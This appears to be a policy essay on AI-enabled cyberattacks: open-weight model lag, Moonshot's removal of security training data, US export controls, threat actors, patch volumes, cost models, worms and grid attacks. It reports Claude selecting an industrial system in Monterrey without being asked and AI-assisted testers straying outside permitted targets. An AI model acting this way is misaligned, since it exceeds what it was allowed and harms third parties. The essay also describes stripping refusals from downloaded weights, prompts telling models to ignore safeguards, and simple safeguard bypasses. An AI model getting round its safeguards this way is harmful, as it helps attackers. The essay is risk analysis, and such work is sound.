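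A restricted release limits who can use a model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting software. Anthropic first offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Those defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). But a restricted release also keeps out defenders who were not invited. Baptista and Chen report for Reuters that Z.ai, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models, raised this complaint and argued that small security teams and developers of open-source software should have such tools too.

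A developer that releases downloadable weights gives up nearly all of this control. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that the developer can't monitor or recall private copies, or ban the people who use them. Before release, it can still train the model to refuse harmful requests, but people who have the weights can often reverse that training easily. Some publish "abliterated" versions with the tendency to refuse already removed, so a beginner doesn't need to know how to remove it.

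Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, is far too large for an ordinary computer. Its 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes of memory even at half a byte each. Most users would therefore rent servers or pay a company to host the model, and that company might notice what they were doing. But an attacker who loses one host can move the weights to another, which a banned Claude user can't do.

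The last route is to buy access from an illicit reseller. In early 2025 Microsoft named several people it accused of using customers' exposed login details to get into AI services, weakening the safeguards and selling access to others. Their buyers mostly wanted fake sexual images, but the same method would work for hacking. The model's developer still has some control because it can cancel the stolen account. The buyer also has to trust a reseller who may be able to read every request, including the names of the buyer's victims, which makes this route unattractive to careful criminals and even more so to spies.

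### How far behind the downloadable models are

Restricting closed models can protect people for as long as the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, lag behind them. To measure the lag, researchers take an open-weight model's score, find the earliest leading closed model that did as well, and count the months between the two releases. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, did this in October for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI. The top open-weight model on their index of cyber ability, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the leading closed models of six to seven months earlier.

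In July, AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading models. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February on short tasks, but in the 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network it got only as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI treats the second comparison as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. For most of 2025 it had measured a gap of six to ten months, so open-weight models had caught up somewhat.

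The lag in general ability looks shorter. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated on 3 December that Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot's newest model, was 93 days behind. Some of the difference may come from timing, because Epoch made its estimate before Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights. AISI then tested K3.1 Pro on three new ranges with stronger security than the older ones (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). It did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June. K3.1 Pro came out in October and its weights in November, so the lag was four months for an attacker willing to use Moonshot's own service and five months for one who wasn't. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range.

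These estimates all have a margin of error, which is easy to miss when they are given in months. When the US standards agency NIST assessed the earlier Kimi K3, it had results from only one cyber benchmark, with 41 tasks, and gave the model a wider range of uncertainty than the others. AISI also thinks its set-up slightly underestimates open-weight models, since it made no special effort to get the best performance from them.

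A model that is six or seven months behind can still be much less capable. AISI estimated in February that the length of task the best models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model six and a half months behind can manage tasks only about 40% as long as the leader's. If progress speeds up, the same lag leaves a bigger gap in ability. CAISI, the part of NIST that tests AI models, concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber when it came out but "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models.

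But an attacker only needs a model good enough to attack the chosen victim, even if better models exist. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of the open-weight model GLM-5.3 on the Firefox browser. Firefox is open source, so its programmers publish a security fix before the finished update reaches users, and anyone who reads the fix can work out the flaw. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each. The exploits needed only one click from the victim. A criminal group could easily afford that, and no AI developer could see it happening.

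The lag gives defenders some time, but whether that is enough depends on the task. Six months is plenty of time to install an update but not long to replace a hospital's old equipment.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and its missing training data

Refusals are easy to strip out of an open-weight model, so Moonshot tried to make K3.1 Pro worse at hacking.

Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, gives the fullest account of what Moonshot did. Moonshot had noticed that its models became better at exploiting software with more training, although nobody was trying to teach them to hack. It traced the skill to security material in the general training data and to a set of security tasks used in reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming material.

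Moonshot then compared the released version with one that had kept the security material. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model got the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code the model chose. The version with the security material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

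The failure rate doubled from 9.5% to 19%, but an attacker would hardly notice. If every task were equally hard and every attempt independent, the success rate per attempt would have fallen from about 54% to 43%, so the attacker would need roughly a quarter more attempts. The removal cancelled about a sixth of the 57 points that the score would otherwise have gained between K3 and K3.1 Pro.

There are two likely reasons it didn't do more. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* (2026) describes the new model as a further-trained version of K3, so the model presumably kept whatever K3 had learned about security. And exploiting software is largely a matter of understanding code, planning and fixing one's own errors, which a good programming model is also supposed to do. A developer who wanted to remove the rest of the skill would probably have to start earlier and accept a model that is worse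 at programming, and few companies will do that while their rivals don't. Moonshot reports that DeepSeek's competing open model scored 85.7% on the same test.

The scores come from Moonshot's own test, but AISI's result is consistent with them. Even with the material removed, K3.1 Pro matched a leading closed model from June. Removing data has an advantage over refusals because it remains effective after someone downloads the model. Restoring the skill requires finding suitable material and retraining the model, which is more work than downloading an abliterated copy. Removing data seems worth doing as prevention, but far too weak to rely on.

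According to Maier, Moonshot said it aimed to avoid pushing the limit of what AI can do in hacking, and that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It wants the ability to spread gradually, so that defenders can use it too. Such a policy controls how fast the capability spreads but still lets everyone have it eventually.

Z.ai instead delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 and first gave the model to vetted security partners for two weeks of safety evaluation. Baptista and Chen report that it also added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, but failed against Claude with its safeguards on. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has a commercial interest in this conclusion.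 However, the non-profit SaferAI had already found much the same with the previous model, GLM-5.2. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the model refused none of the offensive hacking tasks in SaferAI's test.

### The American restrictions of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before the company exported or transferred Mythos and Fable, its most advanced models, to any foreign person anywhere. The requirement also applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this unprecedented, since export controls had not previously covered an AI model or access to one.

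Anthropic responded to the order by disabling Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* describes. The order covered only foreign nationals, but an online service can't easily check every user's nationality. The government did not publish the order. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman (2026) report in *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* that officials were worried about military intelligence services in China, Russia and other countries misusing advanced models.

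In late June the department authorised release to some trusted partners. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and customers regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes the outcome as a fragile truce between the company and the administration.

The government showed that it could get a hosted model switched off almost at once. It couldn't have done this with an open-weight model such as GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released while Anthropic's models were still offline. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that security researchers were already worried about how cheap GLM-5.2 was. Uren (2026) concluded in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that nobody could still restrict such abilities to well-meaning users.

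"Moot" seems too strong, because GLM-5.2 was well behind Anthropic's models and a few months matter to a defender with many flaws to fix. But the restrictions were poorly suited to stopping intelligence services. Chinese intelligence can run Chinese models in private and modify them as it likes. During those eighteen days, the restrictions most affected ordinary customers, including foreign companies trying to secure their own software. No public evidence shows that the order prevented an attack, although such evidence would be hard to find.

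### Criminals

Criminals have been buying AI tools since at least the summer of 2023, when a seller on a hacking forum began to advertise WormGPT, a chatbot without the usual refusals. The seller closed it within a couple of months, but others reused the name. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks examined two later products called WormGPT and found that they were ordinary models, the commercial Grok and the open-weight Mixtral, with instructions to ignore their safeguards.

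That fits the rest of the criminal economy, in which beginners mostly rent or buy ready-made tools. A criminal with little skill wants a tool that works at the press of a button and comes with customer support, rather than a set of model weights.

The documented cases now go well beyond chatbots. The hacker who used Cairn broke into more than 100 sites, and the accounts that Anthropic banned show that many others were trying. So criminals can get the capability, and some use it. This is well established for criminals but not for the other two groups in the popular warning.

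In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that no single task holds back most of the criminal economy, so an AI agent that helps a bit with many tasks could change it more than one that excels at finding software flaws. Saxe envisions one person managing a team of agents that break into networks and spread through them, with only occasional checks on their work. If that person ran a private copy of the model, no company would be monitoring its use.

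This is plausible for breaking in, but less so for getting paid. A criminal still needs a victim who will negotiate and a way to launder the money, and an agent can help more easily with the negotiation than with the laundering. If Saxe is right, the most likely product is probably something like ransomware as a service, where a skilled group sets up the agents and rents them to people who could never have set them up themselves. That would spread the capability much faster than the weights alone would. But it would also create a business with customers, servers and a reputation, and police have some experience of attacking those.

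Profit also affects how criminals use the capability. In May 2021 a ransomware attack by an affiliate of the DarkSide group led Colonial Pipeline to shut down a pipeline that carries nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast. DarkSide said it wanted to make money, not cause problems for society, and within days it said it was closing. US authorities later recovered much of the ransom. Also in May 2021, the Conti group gave Ireland's health service the key to unlock its files for free, though it kept threatening to publish patients' data.

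Criminals have a selfish reason to avoid causing a catastrophe, because it brings much more attention from governments than an attack on a logistics company and usually no more money. Most criminals with a better tool will therefore want more victims of the usual kind. But DarkSide and Conti still did enormous damage, and neither seems to have expected the full consequences.

### Terrorist groups

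There is much less evidence about terrorists. Some use AI for purposes other than cyberattacks. In 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that supporters of the Islamic State were making propaganda news bulletins with AI-generated presenters. American prosecutors said that the man who bombed a fertility clinic in California in May 2025, an attack the FBI called an act of terrorism, had asked an AI chat program about explosives.

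Boko Haram, the jihadist group from north-eastern Nigeria, sometimes comes up in discussions of terrorists and AI. There is little firm public evidence of what it does with AI, and most accounts of its technology concern online propaganda and drones. Its offshoot, Islamic State West Africa Province, has attacked Nigerian army bases with small armed drones. Such attacks belong with the physical threats in the 2018 report, where Brundage and colleagues also put most of their discussion of terrorists. Neither group appears on the public record to have carried out a sophisticated cyberattack, with or without AI.

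Terrorists have tried hacking before. In 2015 Ardit Ferizi stole the personal details of about 1,300 American soldiers and officials in an ordinary breach of an online retailer's customer records. He passed them to the Islamic State, which published them as a list of people to kill. An American drone strike killed Junaid Hussain, the British hacker who had received the list, in August 2015, and an American court sentenced Ferizi to 20 years in prison.

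In April 2015 hackers calling themselves the "Cyber Caliphate" took the French broadcaster TV5Monde off the air. It was the most destructive cyberattack ever claimed in the name of jihadists, but it was probably carried out by someone else, and France has since blamed Russian military intelligence. Claims of responsibility are therefore an unreliable way to count terrorist cyberattacks.

A jihadist with an abliterated model, one whose refusals have been removed, would no longer need to recruit somebody like Hussain. The United States also couldn't eliminate the model with a drone strike, because thousands of people would have copies. On a badly maintained network, the model might carry out most of the attack. This is a reasonable worry, but it is a forecast.

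Terrorists may still make little use of cyberattacks. They generally want violence that people can see, which stealing data or freezing a payroll system doesn't provide. To kill people, a cyberattack usually has to control physical equipment, which is harder than getting into an office network. The intruder at the Monterrey water utility failed at the login page even with Claude's help. A group that already has rifles, explosives and cheap drones may see little reason to attack computers.

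This argument is weaker for people who don't belong to a group. A lone extremist with some technical ability, no weapons and a grudge against a particular company or government may find an AI agent much easier to get than explosives. Such a person has nobody to talk them out of an attack and would be hard to spot in advance. There is no public evidence that this has happened, but it is the part of the warning about terrorists that most deserves watching.

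### States with skilled hackers

States that already have good hackers face almost no barrier to obtaining the capability. They can download the same models as everyone else and easily rent the hardware, and a few can also turn to domestic companies that build their own models. Brundage and colleagues expected these states to get the technology whatever anyone did.

Intelligence agencies have a particular reason to prefer a private copy of a model. If they use an American company's service, the company can see their targets and may tell the American government. An open-weight model six months behind the best one might be more useful to them, because nobody else can read their requests.

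States that are already skilled at hacking mainly gain labour, because AI helps most with the research and programming that very damaging attacks require. An agency with 200 good hackers has to leave most possible targets alone. With cheaper labour, it could monitor a regional ministry or a mid-sized supplier that previously didn't justify assigning a team.

Real cases are beginning to appear. Anthropic disclosed one campaign in 2025. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the consultancy Booz Allen, says that by mid-August 2026 suspected Chinese state actors had reportedly used autonomous tools against several government organisations in an Asian country. The earlier campaign is better evidence, because the details of the later one are unconfirmed and Booz Allen sells the defences that it recommends.

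AI might also reduce these states' advantage, which has rested partly on secret stocks of zero-days. A zero-day is useful only while the software's maker doesn't know about it. If defenders using Mythos Preview can find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in a few months, some of those were probably already in someone's stock. A state with a large stock could lose more from these discoveries than a state with none.

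### States without them

A government with few hackers can already buy some of the capability it lacks. The Israeli company NSO Group, for example, sells governments Pegasus, spyware that breaks into mobile phones. Pegasus is expensive, and either NSO or Israel's defence ministry, which must license its export, can block a sale. A downloadable AI model costs much less, and a government can get one without anyone's approval.

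Of all the states, these could therefore gain the most relative to what they have now, but they would not match the leading ones. Espionage takes people who know which ministry matters, can recognize an important document, and have somewhere to send what they find. AI can translate and sort the documents, as the GPT models did with the data stolen in Mexico, but it can't easily supply an institution that knows what to do with them. A small government that already has a competent secret police might use AI to hack its own dissidents long before it tried to attack another country's power grid.

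Many governments are strong in one area of hacking but weak in others. AI could help them expand into a new area, as it helped the Monterrey attacker with industrial systems.

North Korea shows how badly the three categories fit. It is a poor, isolated state with very good hackers, and it steals like a criminal gang. The FBI blamed it for stealing about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. It became dangerous without needing AI because its government wanted money badly enough to select and train hackers for years. Other governments could have done the same if they had wanted to.

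### From access to attack

The records of criminals, terrorists and states suggest that a lack of skill was only one of the things stopping them from attacking, and sometimes not the main one. Popular versions of the warning, however, tend to be based on the assumption that people who can attack will do so.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 groups worldwide would like to disrupt a hospital network. Fifty have the skill and half of those go ahead, so there are 25 attackers. AI then gives the other 950 the skill as well. If half of them also went ahead, there would be 500 attackers in total. But the groups that most wanted to attack had probably already learned how or hired someone. If only one in fifty of the newcomers goes ahead, there are 19 more attackers, and the total of 44 is worse for hospitals but far less than a twentyfold increase.

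Nobody knows the real fraction, and it surely differs between groups. It is probably highest among criminals, because each attack is another chance to be paid. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, doubts that the wave of serious vulnerability disclosures in October 2026 simply shows what happens once good models are easy to download. Lambert's best guess is that much more work is going into finding and patching flaws behind the scenes, and that strained emergency teams may be a sign that the system is working. Attackers could use a disclosed flaw, but other evidence is needed to show that they have.

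Fear of retaliation also deters some attackers more than others. States have embassies, trade and armies to lose, and they mostly use their hackers to spy, which other states tolerate up to a point. When states do use hackers to cause damage, they often do so in a conflict that has already started. Russian hackers cut off power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers in December 2015, when Russia was already fighting Ukraine. Criminals in countries that won't extradite them have less to fear than states do, and suicidal extremists have almost nothing to fear.

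AI could weaken this restraint by making attackers harder to identify. Investigators often recognise a group by the code it reuses. If thousands of attackers run the same downloaded model, and it writes new tools for each victim, some of those clues will disappear. A state could then take risks that it now avoids, or pass an attack off as a gang's, much as the TV5Monde hackers posed as the Islamic State. Attackers will still make mistakes, as the Cairn users did when they left their control panels open to the internet.

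Attackers may also do more harm than they intend. Claude picked out the industrial system in Monterrey without being asked to, and in Yu and colleagues' experiment, testers with AI were more likely to stray outside their permitted targets. A criminal who would never choose to attack a water supply, because it would attract the police and bring in no extra money, might leave an agent running overnight and find that it had attacked one.

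## Whether cheaper attacks mean more harm

The annual harm from cyberattacks is roughly N × p × D, where N is the number of attempts, p is the share that succeed and D is the average damage from a successful attack. AI has made it cheap to raise N. It also raises p against a network whose defences stay the same, but defenders can use the same models to lower p. D may fall if the new victims are mostly small firms, or rise a great deal if one new attacker causes a catastrophe. If attempts triple and better defences halve the success rate, harm rises by half. If average damage also halves, harm instead falls by a quarter.

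### Why attackers can automate more freely

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in a blog post on 21 September 2026 that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Martin reports that Chismon began with the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' problems are political.

An attacker's agent usually gets clear feedback, because an exploit either works or fails and malware either connects to its operator or doesn't. The agent can therefore keep trying different approaches without human help. Defenders often lack such feedback. A quiet network may mean that a new firewall rule stopped an intruder, that the intruder is hiding, or that nobody was attacking.

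Mistakes also do more harm to defenders than to attackers. If two agents each take 1,000 actions and get 2% of them wrong, the attacker's agent wastes 20 attempts. The defender's agent works on live systems, so it may cause up to 20 faults, such as a patch that cuts off remote access or a rule that blocks customers' payments. Chismon pointed out that some company directors would see little difference between an attack that takes down their IT and a botched defence that does the same. Somebody therefore has to weigh each defensive action and take responsibility for it, which limits how fast the defence can act.

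This argument is strong for people who run networks but much weaker for people who write software. A programmer looking for flaws in an unreleased program gets a clear signal, because a bad input either crashes the program or doesn't, and no hospital depends on the copy being tested. The systems in DARPA's 2025 contest found and patched flaws this way for six days without human help.

Mistakes can hurt attackers too. One clumsy command can expose a spy who wants to stay in a ministry's network for months. A ransomware group whose agent corrupts the files it was supposed to lock has nothing to sell back to the victim. Chismon's description best fits attackers who have many possible victims and no need to stay hidden, like the hacker who used Cairn.

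Chismon suggested that organisations begin with low-risk uses, such as having AI summarise threat reports for human analysts. The post includes a framework for judging whether to automate an action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Most of these criteria would favour automating a one-hour lock on one employee's account but not a change to a whole hospital's firewall.

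The NCSC is also planning a national system called Cyber Shield. Computer Weekly reports that it would use "red" agents to look for weaknesses and "blue" agents to defend against them, and that a person might not need to intervene. But Chismon wrote that nobody has yet made autonomous defence safe enough to use, and that organisations can't wait until someone does.

### Finding and fixing flaws first

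Software makers have one large advantage over attackers, because a single repair protects everyone who installs it. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) describes an early example from 2026, in which Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 security flaws in Firefox during a two-week project with the browser's maker, Mozilla. Fourteen were high-severity, equal to about a fifth of all the high-severity Firefox flaws Mozilla had fixed in the previous year.

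Microsoft releases most of its security fixes once a month, and in late 2025 each release fixed about 100 flaws on average. In October 2026 it fixed more than 1,400, its largest round ever, according to *Microsoft Breaks Patch Tuesday Record Again with 1400+ CVEs* (Muncaster, 2026). It fixed another 1,093 in November. At the late-2025 rate, fixing as many flaws as it did in those two months would have taken about two years. *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (Krebs, 2026) reports that the November release brought the year's total above 5,100 and that Microsoft credits AI with helping to find and fix so many.

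These figures show that defenders are using AI on a large scale, but not how much safer anyone is. Only 63 of the November flaws were critical, and 535 were flaws that give more power to someone who already has access to the machine. Some of the flaws might have gone unnoticed for another twenty years, in which case fixing them gained nothing. If the count fell while the searching continued, that might mean findable flaws were running out, but the drop from October to November is too short a trend to tell.

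A patch also shows attackers where the flaw was. Halstead and Righetti cite a test in which Mythos wrote working demonstration exploits for 18 of 21 recently disclosed flaws in the core of Windows. It produced the first one 31 minutes after the patch came out. When criminals needed a week to write an exploit, a company that installed updates ten days after their release was exposed for three days. If they need half an hour, the same company is exposed for nearly all ten.

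The NCSC now wants internet-facing systems patched within hours. Patching that quickly raises Chismon's problem, because a company that installs an update without testing it may break something its staff rely on. So AI has made the software makers' half of the job much easier while putting more pressure on the people who install the fixes.

Those people differ enormously in what they can do. BCS's *Securing the age of AI*, an interview with GCHQ, describes the biggest emerging risk as a divide between organisations that can adopt AI for defence and those that can't. Utilities, hospitals and transport companies find defence particularly difficult because much of their industrial equipment dates from a time when designers gave little thought to security. Attackers would still have some ways in even if all software were perfect. When AI models reached real systems during developers' security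 evaluations in the summer of 2026, they mostly used basic methods, including exposed login details.

AI probably favours defenders of popular, well-maintained software in the long run, because fixing a flaw removes it for everyone who updates. For now, it probably favours attackers against organisations that update slowly, and that advantage may last much longer against those that can't update at all.

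### The missing surge in attacks

On 22 September Martin observed that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in cyberattacks. This counts against the simplest version of the warning, because Mythos Preview had been in use since April and anyone had been able to download GLM-5.2 since June.

Later evidence is mixed. The Cairn hacker's campaign of break-ins began three days after Martin's article. But Microsoft knew of attackers using only one of the 1,093 flaws it fixed in November. That flaw was in Outlook and could leak login information if a user opened a malicious file. Greig (2026) notes in *Microsoft’s Patch Tuesday surpasses 1,000 bugs for second month in a row* that Benoît Sevens discovered it with Claude's help. Microsoft's count includes only the attacks it knew about on the day of the release, and attackers may since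 have used other flaws on the list against people who haven't installed the update.

Attacks could also be increasing even though no one can show it yet. Intruders often go unnoticed for weeks, and spies for months. Someone then has to investigate, and the victim has to decide whether to tell anybody. Many of the best statistics come out once a year, so a break-in from November 2026 may not appear in them until well into 2027.

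Most victims never report the crime. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) cites the head of the FBI's complaint centre, who said that only 10% to 12% of American victims filed complaints in 2016. The British estimate is about 14%. Suppose victims report 12% of 1,000 crimes one year and 10% of 1,200 crimes the next. The police would receive 120 reports in both years, so the reports would not show the 20% rise in crime. If AI leads criminals towards small firms, and small firms are less likely to report, official figures could miss much of any increase.

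It is also hard to tell whether an attacker used AI. In February 2026 Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, said its incident responders had seen generative AI used to deceive people but little sign of AI coordinating or carrying out attacks. He expected this to happen at some point. According to NCC Group's *International AI Safety Report* (2026), the sign would probably be faster, more competent attackers. But closer cooperation between criminal groups can look the same, since it had already made them much faster at handing over network access.

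Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead” Of Threats* mentions that Google disrupted the first campaign to use a zero-day exploit developed by AI. This confirms that criminals or spies have the ability, but a single campaign is little evidence of how often they use it.

The absence of a visible surge is therefore good evidence against a very large increase, but weak evidence against an increase of 10% or 20%. If ransomware attacks had grown tenfold over the summer, enough hospitals and factories would have stopped working for people to notice, even if nine in ten victims kept quiet.

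### What a small increase would cost

An increase in cybercrime too small to detect could still cost more than any single cyberattack on record. In 2026, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) published three studies aimed at quantifying different kinds of harm. The first, by Lukosiute and colleagues, estimates the current cost of cybercrime.

Existing estimates of the harm from cyberattacks ranged from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars a year, partly because security companies get publicity from large numbers. Lukosiute and colleagues examined 27 of them and then made their own. They scaled up a British government survey of businesses to the whole world and got about $200 billion a year in stolen money and the cost of responding to attacks. They used an American academic survey to estimate another $200 billion in losses to individuals. Adding about $100 billion of spending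 on defence brings the total to roughly $500 billion, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

They preferred surveys because a large, representative sample includes victims who never went to the police. Estimates based on complaints depend heavily on a guess about what share of losses victims report. Americans and some foreign victims reported losses of $16.6 billion to the FBI in 2024. If those were 10% of the true losses, and the world economy is 3.8 times the size of America's, global losses were about $630 billion. If victims had reported 90%, the same calculation would give about $70 billion.

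With a baseline of $500 billion, a 20% increase adds $100 billion a year, the level of harm OpenAI uses to decide which capabilities to track as potentially catastrophic. A 0.2% increase adds $1 billion, the threshold in a California law on frontier AI. A 20% increase could plausibly come from criminals doing what they already do a bit more efficiently. Because the baseline is uncertain, a 20% increase might add anywhere from $20 billion to $200 billion.

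The damage total includes a great deal of online fraud, so if AI increased hacking by 20% and left fraud unchanged, the total would rise by much less than 20%. It also counts spending on defence as damage, so a company that buys better security and stops every attack would push the total up. It leaves out lost business, stolen designs and the suffering of patients whose operations a hospital postpones, which may be the worst part of an attack on a hospital. Lukosiute and colleagues also don't estimate how much AI has increased crime. Their model only converts an assumed percentage increase into dollars.

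### Worms

A worm is malicious software that spreads from one computer to another by itself. Halstead and Righetti studied worms that encrypt, wipe or corrupt data on a large number of machines. The best-known examples are WannaCry and NotPetya, both from 2017. They estimate that WannaCry caused about $1 billion of damage and NotPetya about $10 billion. Both could have done much more damage, but WannaCry contained an accidental off switch that halted it after seven hours, and NotPetya's makers had designed it to limit the damage to Ukraine. Halstead and Righetti think worst-case versions could have cost around $100 billion.

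They chose worms partly because one difficult step, developing what they call an "elite exploit", seems to hold most attackers back. Such an exploit must take over a machine remotely without the user doing anything, gain at least administrator privileges, and work on more than 10 million systems. A leak in April 2017 came close to testing this idea. A group called the Shadow Brokers published exploits of this kind that the US National Security Agency had developed, and within two months other people had used them in both WannaCry and NotPetya.

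The model divides attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each class it multiplies the chance that its members could launch such a worm within a year by the chance that at least one of them would want to. Call the result pᵢ. The chance of at least one attack is then

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₅)

and the expected damage from the first attack is P times the damage such a worm would do. As an illustration with only two classes, suppose that states have a 10% chance of launching a worm and individual hackers have a 5% chance. P is 1 − 0.9 × 0.95, or 14.5%. If AI raises the hackers' chance to 25%, P becomes 32.5%. For a worm that does $10 billion of damage, expected damage rises from $1.45 billion to $3.25 billion a year, so AI has added $1.8 billion.

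Halstead and Righetti then asked what would happen if AI let a quarter of individual professional hackers develop an elite exploit with three months of full-time work. They assumed that anyone could download the AI model and that it had no safeguards. In that case, the risk model implies roughly $1 billion to $10 billion of extra expected damage a year from the first major worm.

They also surveyed cybersecurity experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. The median expert put the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 at 41% if AI had this ability, about 3.5 times the chance without it. The median superforecaster put it at 15%, three times their estimate without the ability. Estimates of total yearly damage from worms rose from $15 billion to $67 billion among experts and from $10 billion to $33 billion among superforecasters.

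The totals are hard to believe. WannaCry and NotPetya together cost about $11 billion, or only about $1 billion a year over a decade, and Halstead and Righetti themselves find the respondents' baselines of $10 billion to $15 billion implausible. The relative increases may be more reliable, but they are still guesses from only 17 to 21 people per round, and only eight experts answered the first round.

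The estimate could be too high because the risk model leaves out any benefit to defenders, and thousands of extra fixes in 2026 must have removed at least some of the flaws that a worm could use. It could also be too low, because the model leaves out worms that change their methods as they spread. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, by Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, describes one that uses AI to plan a separate attack on each machine, so patching a single flaw would not stop it.

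Willingness is perhaps the hardest part to estimate. From 1998 to 2005, individual hackers regularly released worms that infected between thousands and tens of millions of computers, which suggests that plenty of people would do it if they could. But today's criminals can profit from ransomware instead, and they have good reason to avoid the attention a worm would bring. An attacker might also release a worm without intending much damage. Several respondents thought that less skilled people were more likely to cause a disaster by accident because they aim their attacks badly.

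AI has advanced faster than the survey's respondents expected. The median expert thought AI would reach this level in 2031, and the median superforecaster said 2029. Both forecasts predate Anthropic's announcement of Mythos. Mythos produced working exploits 181 times for the same Firefox flaws that Opus 4.6 had exploited twice in several hundred attempts. Halstead and Righetti wrote in July that a Mythos-level model with open weights and no safeguards might well meet their definition.

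Such a model may now exist. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone has been able to download since November, matched Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's tests, though those tests involved attacking simulated networks rather than writing elite exploits. Nobody has released a large AI-built worm since then, but too little time has passed for that to be very reassuring.

Most survey respondents thought that giving selected defenders a four-month head start before a model's open release would reduce the risk, though several doubted that four months was enough. The defenders in Project Glasswing had about seven months between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of K3.1 Pro's weights. They found thousands of flaws in that time, but many of their customers will not have installed the fixes.

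### From an intrusion to a national blackout

A worm can do enormous damage with one very good exploit, but an attack on a power grid needs many other things too, so it better shows what it takes to get from breaking in to causing a catastrophe. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* examines an attack that does $100 billion of economic damage, which would require a week-long blackout for about 100 million people.

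The largest attack usually cited for comparison is the one on Ukraine's power grid in December 2015. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise of a power grid in eastern Ukraine* reports that more than 230,000 people lost power for up to six hours, which is at most about 1.4 million person-hours. GovAI's blackout comes to 16.8 billion person-hours, about 12,000 times as many, which fits its estimate of four orders of magnitude.

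Even the attack on Ukraine's power grid took a lot of organising. Dragos' *Ten Years After Ukraine’s Power Grid Cyberattack* describes how the attackers struck three power companies and more than 50 substations. They also destroyed workstations, damaged the software inside equipment and cut operators' communications to slow the repairs, but power returned within hours.

GovAI considers two ways attackers could cause the much larger blackout. They could physically damage equipment that takes a long time to replace. Or they could set off a cascading failure, in which the loss of some parts of the grid overloads others, and then keep operators from restoring power. Either way, they would have to coordinate many different abilities against dozens or hundreds of targets, and GovAI sees the operational capacity this requires as the main obstacle.

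In an older scenario from the insurance market Lloyd's, attackers needed to take down only 10% of the generators they targeted to cause a widespread blackout, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. That makes causing the blackout in GovAI's scenario look easier. But the attackers would also have to keep the power off for a week while thousands of engineers try to restore it, which is probably harder.

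Code can be a small part of the cost of such an operation, as it was with Stuxnet. Halstead and Righetti report that the malware cost between millions and tens of millions of dollars. The head of the CIA at the time put the whole operation at $1 billion to $2 billion, including spies and mock centrifuges for testing the malware. Even if AI had written the malware for free, the operation would have cost almost as much.

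Coordination may become less of an obstacle, since AI can do that work too. The Cairn hacker, for example, ran attacks that would once have taken a large team. But those attacks didn't have to be simultaneous, and none required knowledge of a particular transformer. GovAI expects that AI agents able to manage a whole grid attack for a beginner would be so capable that they would pose worse dangers in other areas. It therefore thinks the $100 billion scenario is a poor trigger for costly precautions designed around it.

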